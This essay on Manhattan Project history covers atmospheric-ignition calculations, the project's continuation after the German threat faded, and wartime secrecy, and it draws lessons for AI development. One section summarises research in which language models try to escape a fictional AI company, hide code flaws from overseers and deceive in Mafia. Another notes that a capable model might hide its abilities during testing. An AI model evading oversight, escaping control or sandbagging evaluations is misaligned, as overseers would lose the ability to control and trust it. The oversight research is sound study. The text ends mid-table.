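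Meanwhile Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to fuse, and found it "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, this soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he came back. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the theorist Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943.

The physicists considered whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere long before the test and concluded that it would not, but their answer rested on theory alone. As Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could strictly rule out ignition. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb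 at the time and had a reason to draw that contrast.

By July 1945 ignition had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on it. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons, would fail. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project from Washington, was less sure. When the flash lasted longer than he had expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited.

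### Why the reaction dies out

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. The outcome that worried the physicists most was a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit of energy, and one fission releases about 200 of them. The fast helium nucleus heats the nitrogen around it, which could make more nuclei fuse. But the hot air also loses energy. Its atoms have come apart, and the loose electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Cold air is transparent enough to these X-rays that they carry their energy away. Whether the reaction can spread depends on a ratio that the physicists called the safety factor:

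S = rate of energy loss / rate of energy release

If S is greater than 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

The calculation that people now cite comes from LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, places it before the test and says the project went ahead despite the doubts at the end of the report. Nobody at Trinity could have read those doubts, although the lack of measurements that prompted them already existed in 1945.

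The three physicists chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough. This gave nitrogen a fusion cross section of 2 barns, or 2,000 millibarns. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a LessWrong forum post that works through the physicists' report, the true figure probably never reaches 1 barn.

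Even on these assumptions, S stayed above 1 at every temperature. It was in the thousands when the air was cooler, but fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but no bomb could come close to heating enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region before they could heat it. Heating a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the energy from splitting every nucleus in some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all of that energy went into the air. The physicists thought that at most 1 per cent would. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. The LessWrong post puts the shortfall at a factor of about a hundred million.

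Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed that air might burn in some more complicated way that they had not considered. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

That work followed as the weapons grew. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke report that they fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists making the measurements what they were for. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using fusion rates far above the measured ones. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5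 per cent to the energy of the explosion, and *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) called ignition "completely impossible".

### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts also say that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million, and that the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces this to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports Bethe's view that there had never been any such probability, because ignition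 was impossible.

The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million. A 2025 paper on AI, co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the story apocryphal but gives the number as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ninety times larger.

Another reason to doubt that such a limit governed anything is that Bethe's calculation and LA-602 both compared physical quantities, and neither produced a probability to compare with three in a million. A safety factor of 1.6 does not correspond to a particular chance of disaster. Bethe did not always claim certainty, however. *Time* reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", a weaker claim than the one he made to the *Bulletin* thirty years later.

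The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different account in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's survival. *Trinity Bomb Test* (LaForge 2025) quotes the passage, in which Compton's condition is that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. This condition comes from Compton's memoir and contains no number. It is stricter than Buck's version, because it allows no acceptable risk, and closer to what Bethe thought he had shown. But Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so it is hard to see how Compton could have applied either condition himself. The physicists also seem to have settled the matter among themselves, as Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they ever raised it with the civilian officials above them.

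### When the calculation was wrong: Castle Bravo

The physicists were right about nitrogen, but they made mistakes about other fusion reactions. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, and that they later found this very difficult.

A more dangerous mistake came on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers treated lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and more neutrons. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reproduces press reports that officials had expected four to six megatons. The bomb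 yielded fifteen megatons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and President Eisenhower said that the result had "surprised and astonished" the scientists.

Leaving out one reaction made the Bravo prediction wrong by a factor of at least two and a half. An error of that size in LA-602 would have wiped out the margin of 1.6, but it would have made almost no difference to the other part of the argument, in which the bomb fell short by a factor of a hundred million. The case against ignition was strong because it did not depend on the narrow margin alone, and because LA-602 deliberately erred towards overstating the danger, whereas Bravo's designers had been trying to predict the actual yield.

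Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the general form of this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is the disaster and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would leave a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times the argument's figure. So a calculated risk of three in a million would have meant little unless physicists very rarely made serious mistakes in such calculations, and the Bravo test shows that their record was not that good.

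### The "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported Tegmark's call for AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before they release very powerful systems. He said his own calculation had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind this call, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence.

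The researchers studied whether a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to prevent it. In one game, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another looked for it. In another, a model tried to escape from a fictional AI company. The other two were a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer. The researchers rated each model's play the way chess federations rate players, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability.

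They then used these lines to estimate how often "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, would succeed across a total gap of 400 rating points. At that gap, the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about ten points for every one the weaker scored. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in the debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent with the flawed programs and 9.4 per cent in the escape game.

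Tegmark's 90 per cent is roughly the rate at which oversight failed in the last three games, and applying it to the real world requires several further assumptions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple and that the models deceived only because the researchers told them to. They say their method could estimate the Compton constant once someone applies it to realistic training and monitoring, but so far they have applied it only to language models playing games such as Mafia.

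### Whether a number would help

Engels and colleagues want numerical estimates of risk because other dangerous industries have them. American regulators require fewer than one fatality per hundred thousand flight hours and less than one chance in ten thousand a year that a reactor's core is damaged. Engels and colleagues also think even a rough method would help, since experts disagree so widely. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the risk of losing control at 10 to 20 per cent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as calling it negligible. However, estimates for AI would be harder to check. Engineers can test their estimates for aircraft and reactors against accident records and the failure rates of parts, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

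Häggström, a mathematician who thinks the danger is severe, writes that no reliable risk estimates exist for the release of a new AI model. He still uses numbers to test what people would accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also objects to judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model carried that much risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The bomb's makers faced a similar problem when they moved to hydrogen bombs and underwater tests, but better measurements settled the question for all of them.

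The episode is weaker evidence for the claim that competitors will risk global catastrophe. In a 2026 comment on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. The LessWrong post replies that the physicists had ruled out ignition with reasonable certainty before the test. (The worry was about nitrogen.) But Zhao's point has some merit. According to Nautilus, fear of a German bomb persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to continue the project while others worked out the risk, instead of pausing it until they had an answer.

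AI companies could copy much of what the physicists did without needing a theory of AI. Teller raised an awkward question inside the project, Oppenheimer took it to his superior, and a colleague who was a fusion expert checked it. Later the physicists deliberately overstated the danger, wrote down what they could not rule out, and kept measuring.

Bethe's confidence required a theory. Physicists knew how much energy a bomb released, and they could list the reactions between nuclei in air and put an upper limit on each, but nobody can list the ways an AI system might escape control. The closest AI equivalent to the argument about heating the air is evidence that a model is too weak to do serious harm, whatever it tries. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and called for more research. But each generation of models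 is more capable, so the margin of safety shrinks, and no one can say that it was ever a factor of a hundred million. Häggström adds that a capable model might hide its abilities during testing.

He therefore argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Companies could adopt this requirement, which is close to the condition in Compton's memoir, without first agreeing on a probability.

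## Why the work continued after the German threat faded

Fear of a German bomb kept the project going in 1942 while its physicists worked out whether a bomb could ignite the air. In November 1944 American investigators found papers showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Trinity test took place less than eight months later.

People draw two lessons about races from this history. One is that better intelligence would have ended the race, because the Allies were racing against a bomb programme that did not exist. The other is that people who join a dangerous project for a stated reason will stop when that reason no longer applies.

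### What the Allies knew about Germany

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff that "almost no real information is available" about German progress. He guessed that Germany might be six months to a year ahead. By then the German army had given up the uranium project and Speer had turned to rockets.

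Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), a study of American atomic intelligence, explains why the Americans knew so little. The physicists who first took on the job had no training in intelligence work. Professional agents did not know enough physics to recognise what mattered, and teaching them would have spread knowledge of the American project. The intelligence services also distrusted one another. In September 1943 General Marshall put Groves, who was already directing the bomb project, in charge of all atomic intelligence abroad, including judging how close the enemy was to a bomb.

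The British had started tracking German nuclear research in April 1940, when the MAUD Committee listed German scientists to watch. They read German journals, checked which physicists were still teaching, and followed Germany's purchases of uranium and heavy water. They also had an agent in Germany, the well-connected scientist Paul Rosbaud, whom Kramish's *Rosbaud* calls Britain's most valuable agent there. Kramish may overrate him, since he also credits Rosbaud with the Oslo Report, a 1939 leak about German weapons that came from Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at Siemens. In the summer of 1942, three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant in Norway secretly told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018).

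The British could see that Germany had physicists and raw materials, but they found no large industrial effort connecting the two, and by the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. The intelligence agencies shared this news, though late. Early in 1944 Groves was discussing the German threat with Sir John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, and by then one of Groves's officers had a desk in the British atomic energy office. Military History Now argues that the atomic age might have been prevented if the agencies had shared such news, but Groves was not willing to rely on the British conclusion.

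Some of the American reasons for doubting that the German threat had faded look strange now. German physicists were still publishing articles on atomic physics and isotope separation. American censors kept these subjects out of print, and Georgy Flerov had correctly inferred an American project from the missing papers. American analysts wrongly concluded that Germany had a project too and was publishing the articles to mislead them, though the obvious explanation was that Germany did not think the work mattered to the war. The analysts had also learned a good deal about German rockets, because people could watch the test flights, but almost nothing about German uranium work, and they took this silence as a sign of exceptional secrecy.

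Groves and his aides also tried not to assume that the Germans would work the way Americans did. This is usually good practice in intelligence, but it meant that the absence of a plant like Oak Ridge in Germany did not prove that Germany had no bomb project. Oppenheimer told Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, that a German might find a way to separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". Groves thought Germany could make plutonium with much less effort than the Americans if it ignored safety and exposed Jewish prisoners to the radiation.

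Then, in December 1943, Niels Bohr reached the United States and told Furman about Heisenberg's 1941 visit to Copenhagen. In a letter he drafted after the war but never sent, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If Bohr told Furman the same, one of the world's most respected physicists was contradicting the British, though his information was more than two years old.

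Reasoning like this meant that very little evidence gathered from a distance could reassure Groves. He could dismiss a report that Germany had no project as disinformation, and put a lack of reports down to secrecy. The British reached the right conclusion from similar evidence, so better analysis was possible. But wrongly believing in a German bomb would waste money, while wrongly dismissing one might lose the war.

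### The attacks on the heavy-water plant

Groves tried to slow the Germans down without waiting for certainty. He pressed the British to attack the plant at Vemork, near the Norwegian town of Rjukan. The plant supplied the heavy water for German reactor experiments. In September 1942 the Americans estimated that it was sending Germany about 120 kilograms a month, according to the extract from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025).

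| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | British troops in gliders | The gliders crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors |
| 27 February 1943 | Norwegian commandos with explosives | All eighteen high-concentration cells and half a ton of heavy water destroyed |
| 16 November 1943 | 140 American bombers | Power station destroyed, much of the heavy-water plant untouched |
| 20 February 1944 | A bomb on the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water | 39 barrels sunk and 26 people drowned, most of them Norwegian civilians |

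British intelligence first estimated that the commandos had put the plant out of action for two years, then cut the estimate to twelve months. The plant was running again in April, less than two months after the raid. The bombing did more lasting damage by persuading the Germans to move production to Germany than by hitting the plant, because the heavy water they shipped was then exposed to the attack on the ferry. Groves writes in his memoir that high officials in Berlin probably did not appreciate how valuable heavy water might be.

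Each attack also risked showing the Germans what interested the Allies. Swedish newspapers guessed the purpose of the commando raid, and in April 1943 the *New York Times* reported that heavy water might be a source of atomic power for weapons. Harold Urey, who had discovered heavy water, told reporters he knew of no way to use it in explosives. When the bombers attacked Vemork that November, other aircraft hit targets across northern and western Europe to disguise the real one. Groves also wanted to bomb physics institutes in Germany, and the request to Marshall said that killing the scientists there would be "particularly advantageous".

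The raids probably kept Germany from getting a working reactor. According to the 2025 simulation, the last German reactor, at Haigerloch, was about 2.2 tons of heavy water short. An undamaged plant making 120 kilograms a month would have supplied that in about a year and a half. But a working reactor would not have led to a bomb in time, so the sabotage, in which people died, delayed German reactor research without changing the outcome of the war.

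### Strasbourg and the captured uranium

Groves sent a team called the Alsos mission to investigate German nuclear research. It followed the Allied armies into Italy, France and Germany, questioning scientists and searching laboratories. Its commander was Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer. From May 1944 its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of his European colleagues. Goudsmit did not work on the Manhattan Project, so he could not reveal its secrets if the Germans captured him.

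The first evidence was largely inconclusive. Two Italian physicists had no direct knowledge of German work. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot-Curie said that the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit thought Joliot-Curie was in no position to know. In September the records of a Belgian mining company showed that it had sent Germany more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium since 1940, which gave anyone who feared a hidden German project more reason to worry.

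In late November the mission reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had given university posts to several nuclear physicists, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Goudsmit and a colleague read the physicists' papers, mostly ordinary letters and memos, and learned that Germany had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction. Goudsmit, quoted by HistoryNet, thought the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

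The papers convinced Goudsmit, but Groves still wanted to find the uranium. In April 1945 his men discovered about 1,100 tons of ore near Stassfurt, in central Germany. In his report to Marshall, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), Groves wrote that as long as the ore was hidden, nobody could be sure that Germany was not preparing atomic weapons, and that its capture seemed to rule this out "definitely". Germany surrendered about two weeks later.

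### Why the project carried on

By the time Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers in November 1944, American and British leaders were already considering using the bomb against Japan. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project had discussed where to use the first one. Most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific, because if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that a finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan, in a memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

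Wellerstein describes a gradual shift in the project's goal, from a deterrent against Germany to a first-strike weapon against Japan. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, he adds that this shift makes some scientists less inconsistent than they seem. Szilard pushed for the bomb early and opposed its use later, but the project's goal had changed in between.

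Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) stated the project's new purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. He wrote that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives and money, and that the United States would be much safer in the future if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. His statement of purpose does not mention a German bomb.

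Money was another reason to continue. By the end of 1944 the government had spent about 1.3 billion dollars, roughly two-thirds of what the project would cost by the end of 1945. Finishing would cost only about half as much again, which made sense even without counting past spending, if the bomb was still worth having. Past spending also worried officials. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy for Roosevelt, warned him that if a project costing nearly two billion dollars failed, relentless investigation and criticism would follow. Officials could explain a success to Congress much more easily than a decision to stop.

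Some people in the project were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Groves testified at a government hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking command he had come to regard Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. On 15 March 1945, before Germany surrendered, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Groves had requested the raid because Soviet troops were about to take the area.

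The war with Japan was probably enough to keep the work going. It was still killing Americans, and a president who shelved a nearly finished weapon would have had to explain why. Concern about the Soviet Union gave Groves a reason to continue beyond the war with Japan, but there is stronger evidence of this concern in Groves than in Roosevelt. The work could continue without the scientists' agreement as long as they stayed.

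### Joseph Rotblat's departure

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied. He came to Liverpool in 1939 to work with the physicist James Chadwick. He had already thought of an atomic bomb and hated the idea. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one, and he proposed to Chadwick that they work on a bomb. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944.

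That March Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. Around the same time, Bohr was warning Rotblat about a postwar nuclear arms race. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled Groves saying at the dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat acknowledged that he might not have the exact words. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, he remembered Groves calling it only "one purpose", a weaker claim (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Groves's 1954 testimony makes either version believable.

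Rotblat had also seen how much labour and industry the bomb took, and he doubted that Germany could manage it during the war. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, he says in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Groves kept worrying for the same reason. In October 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin questioned the date because it came before Strasbourg, but Rotblat insisted on it, and it fits what the British had concluded a year earlier. Rotblat therefore acted on the kind of evidence that Groves had found insufficient.

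When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, its head of security produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could use the dates in the file to show that agents had invented the conversations it reported. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

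Rotblat described why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists planned to argue about using the bomb after the test. Others hoped that it would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that the scientists in these groups had a social conscience, and that most of the others were content to let somebody else decide. He was writing forty years later about people he had disagreed with, but some of them gave similar accounts. Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 television interview that he had joined because of Germany and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

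Many of Rotblat's colleagues did not know in the winter of 1944–45 that the German threat had gone, because news of the Strasbourg papers reached Los Alamos much later. The fact that they stayed through that winter is therefore little evidence of whether people stop working on a weapon once their reason for building it is gone. They all knew once Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the work continued through to the Trinity test.

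The museum and *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in *Science*, both call Rotblat the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. He may well be the only one whose moral reasons became public. But security officers had given Rotblat a cover story, and he did not publish his real reason for decades. Another scientist who left for moral reasons but quietly gave a family excuse would look the same as one who had family trouble. The claim also leaves out people who refused to join, such as Lise Meitner, who turned down a British invitation. Most of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb, so they had no chance to object to it.

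Rotblat went into medical physics, spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. In 1985 he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because morality seems to "get thrown overboard" once fighting starts.

### The reasons AI developers give

Many people at frontier AI companies think superintelligence might destroy civilisation, yet they keep working on it. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looks for an explanation in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He finds that the bomb's builders and AI developers share several reasons for their work, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it.

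One explanation is that nobody can hold back science. Tallarita quotes Oppenheimer's remark that scientists find deep things because it is possible to find them. This explains the discovery of fission well, since it took only a few people and some laboratory equipment. It explains the bomb less well, because a government had to decide to pay for one. Similarly, a new method of training AI might appear anywhere, but the largest models exist because a few companies and their investors choose to pay for them.

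Another reason given for working on the bomb was that the enemy would build it otherwise. Tallarita's main example is Frisch and Peierls in 1940, when nobody could check whether this was true. He also quotes Chadwick, who remembered realising in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and that "some country" would use it. Chadwick said in 1969 that he had taken sleeping pills every night since. His argument did not depend on a particular enemy, so the news that Germany had no bomb could not refute it. Chadwick passed that news to Rotblat in 1944 and stayed on as head of the British mission.

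The same difference matters in AI. Evidence could overturn a developer's claim that China will build superintelligence first, but if the claim is only that somebody will, no finding about any one rival would give the developer a reason to stop. Even disproving the claim about China is unlikely to stop a developer if a new rival can take China's place, as the Soviet Union took Germany's for Groves.

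Tallarita also cites the bomb's appeal as a mark of national power, which better explains why governments want such a weapon than why scientists make one. His last reason is that people who understand a danger often cannot believe in it. He includes himself, because he read about the risks of superintelligence in 2015 and has not changed his life much. The Los Alamos scientists of 1944 are a poor example of this, since most of them expected the bomb to work. The scientists who put off arguing about its use until after the test are a closer parallel to AI developers who plan to worry about dangerous abilities once a model has them.

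The comparison with AI is limited because the danger comes from a different source. The bomb's makers feared what an enemy would do with one, so evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb removed the danger that had led them to join the project. Many AI developers fear the systems they are building. Learning that no rival was close would remove their best argument for hurrying but leave that danger in place, so they would have a stronger reason to slow down than Rotblat's colleagues had.

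### Verification, stopping conditions and sabotage

Better intelligence in 1944 would not have ended the project, because Japan had already replaced Germany as the target. It might have had more effect in 1941 or 1942, before the factories existed. But the German army lost interest only in the winter of 1941–42, just as the American programme was growing, so a spy could have discovered little before then. An accurate report in the summer of 1942 could at most have started an argument about priorities.

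Physical evidence finally satisfied Groves. In AI, the nearest equivalent to uranium ore is advanced chips, which are held in large data centres that use a great deal of power. Groves's London office studied aerial photographs of German-controlled mines and measured the ore piled outside, and satellites can monitor data centres in a similar way. A suspicious government could still fear that its rival had learned to train models with far fewer chips, the same kind of worry as Oppenheimer's kitchen sink. The Alsos mission could settle such doubts because Allied armies had cleared its way to the German laboratories. Countries at peace need each other's permission to inspect, and they would need it before the project acquired a second purpose.

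In 1942, nobody in charge wrote down what would make the United States stop work on the bomb. If Roosevelt had stated that the bomb was only a deterrent against Germany, he could still have changed his mind when the war with Japan continued, but he would have had to do so openly, at least among his advisers. Instead, the purpose shifted without a single decision that a critic could oppose. Someone independent also needs to judge when a condition for stopping has been met. Groves ran the project, judged the German threat, and controlled what his scientists heard about it. An AI company that promises to slow down if its rivals are far behind, and then decides for itself how far behind they are, has the same conflict of interest.

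The Norwegian raids are a mixed precedent for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between states competing for superintelligence. The raids worked as well as they did because Germany relied on one plant for a material it could not easily get elsewhere. AI has a similar weak point in the few factories that make advanced chips, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to many places. The attackers also overestimated the damage at first, and the raids did not reassure them: Groves still feared a German bomb more than a year after the ferry sank. Britain and the United States were already at war with Germany, so they did not have to worry that destroying a factory would start a war.

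## What wartime secrecy achieved and what Soviet spies obtained

While Groves investigated what Germany was doing, he also tried to hide his own project from Germany, the Soviet Union, the press and most of the American government. Germany learned almost nothing useful. The Soviet Union knew about the bomb before Groves took command, and by October 1945 it had a very detailed description of the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

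People who want to lock down AI research often have the Manhattan Project's guards and fences in mind. Aschenbrenner's plan for a secure research site, for instance, resembles Los Alamos. Such plans are based on the assumption that secrecy protected the American lead in the 1940s and that similar measures would protect a lead in AI.

### Compartmentalisation, and the exception at Los Alamos

Until the spring of 1942 the uranium project relied on the modest security rules of a civilian research agency. Then it began signing contracts with industrial firms and hiring tens of thousands of people, which made secrets much harder to keep, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. In a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the historian of science Steven Shapin writes that the army already knew how to protect secrets. It vetted people, fenced installations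 and censored communications. Above all, it insisted on compartmentalisation. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Compartmentalisation limits what any one spy can steal, but it also keeps colleagues from helping one another. Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos needed open discussion to solve its hardest problems, and the laboratory held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that its speakers said too much about the project as a whole. According to the Department of Energy, he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos badly needed that information. The plutonium crisis of 1944 suggests that Oppenheimer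 was right about the colloquium. Segrè's measurements ruined the gun designers' plans, and a laboratory that had kept the two groups apart might have discovered the problem much later.

Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and wartime press censorship kept most news of the project out of the papers, but people still talked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) takes its figures from the project's official history. Project agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.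 Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The official history attributes people's discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers.

Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, calls the security culture at Los Alamos "security theater" because it exposed no spies despite all the effort. In the autumn of 1944, security officers were building a file of invented conversations on Joseph Rotblat, who was not a spy. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had arrived at Los Alamos that August with the same British mission as Rotblat.

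### What Germany knew

Groves's secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) looked for evidence that it worked but found little published on the question. On 4 August 1945, two days before Hiroshima, Gerlach told his fellow prisoners at Farm Hall that he had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium and that the reports he received were absurd. A contact of Heisenberg's in Switzerland once reported that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. Heisenberg also recalled an official asking him in 1944 about a rumour that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version of the story he replied that this was impossible, and in another that it was quite possible.

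The best evidence of what Germany knew is a February 1945 memo from J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, to one of Roosevelt's closest aides. The FBI was running a radio station that Germany believed its own agent controlled. Berlin had asked the station where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium, how they protected their staff from neutrons and how they coated uranium rods. Wellerstein points out that someone trying to build a reactor would ask these questions. Whoever wrote them did not ask about separating uranium-235, and evidently did not know that the Americans already had huge graphite reactors at Hanford.

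Groves's secrecy was only one reason for this ignorance. The Allies had thoroughly penetrated German intelligence, and the German physicists believed that they were ahead and that the Allies would want to buy their research after the war. Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on fission since early 1940, but apparently nobody in Germany had drawn Flerov's conclusion in time. Groves also planted false information. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, his biographer Stan Norris describes a message that Groves sent to Berlin in 1944 through captured agents. Security officers wanted it to deny that America was doing any atomic research, but Groves had it name a few academics doing minor work, which he thought more believable.

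It is much less clear that keeping Germany ignorant changed anything. To have even a slim chance of building a bomb, Germany would have had to start by about mid-1940, before the United States had a crash programme to hide.

### What the Soviet Union received

The Soviet Union's first big spying success came in London. John Cairncross, one of the spies it had recruited at Cambridge University, was private secretary to a minister who saw secret war papers. In September 1941 he passed on a summary of the MAUD report, which American scientists had received only that summer. The table follows Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, with a few details from the historian David Holloway (Nuclear Museum, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018).

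| Date | Source | What the Soviet Union learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | Britain thought a uranium bomb feasible |
| Early 1942 | Several | Britain, America and Germany were all working on a bomb |
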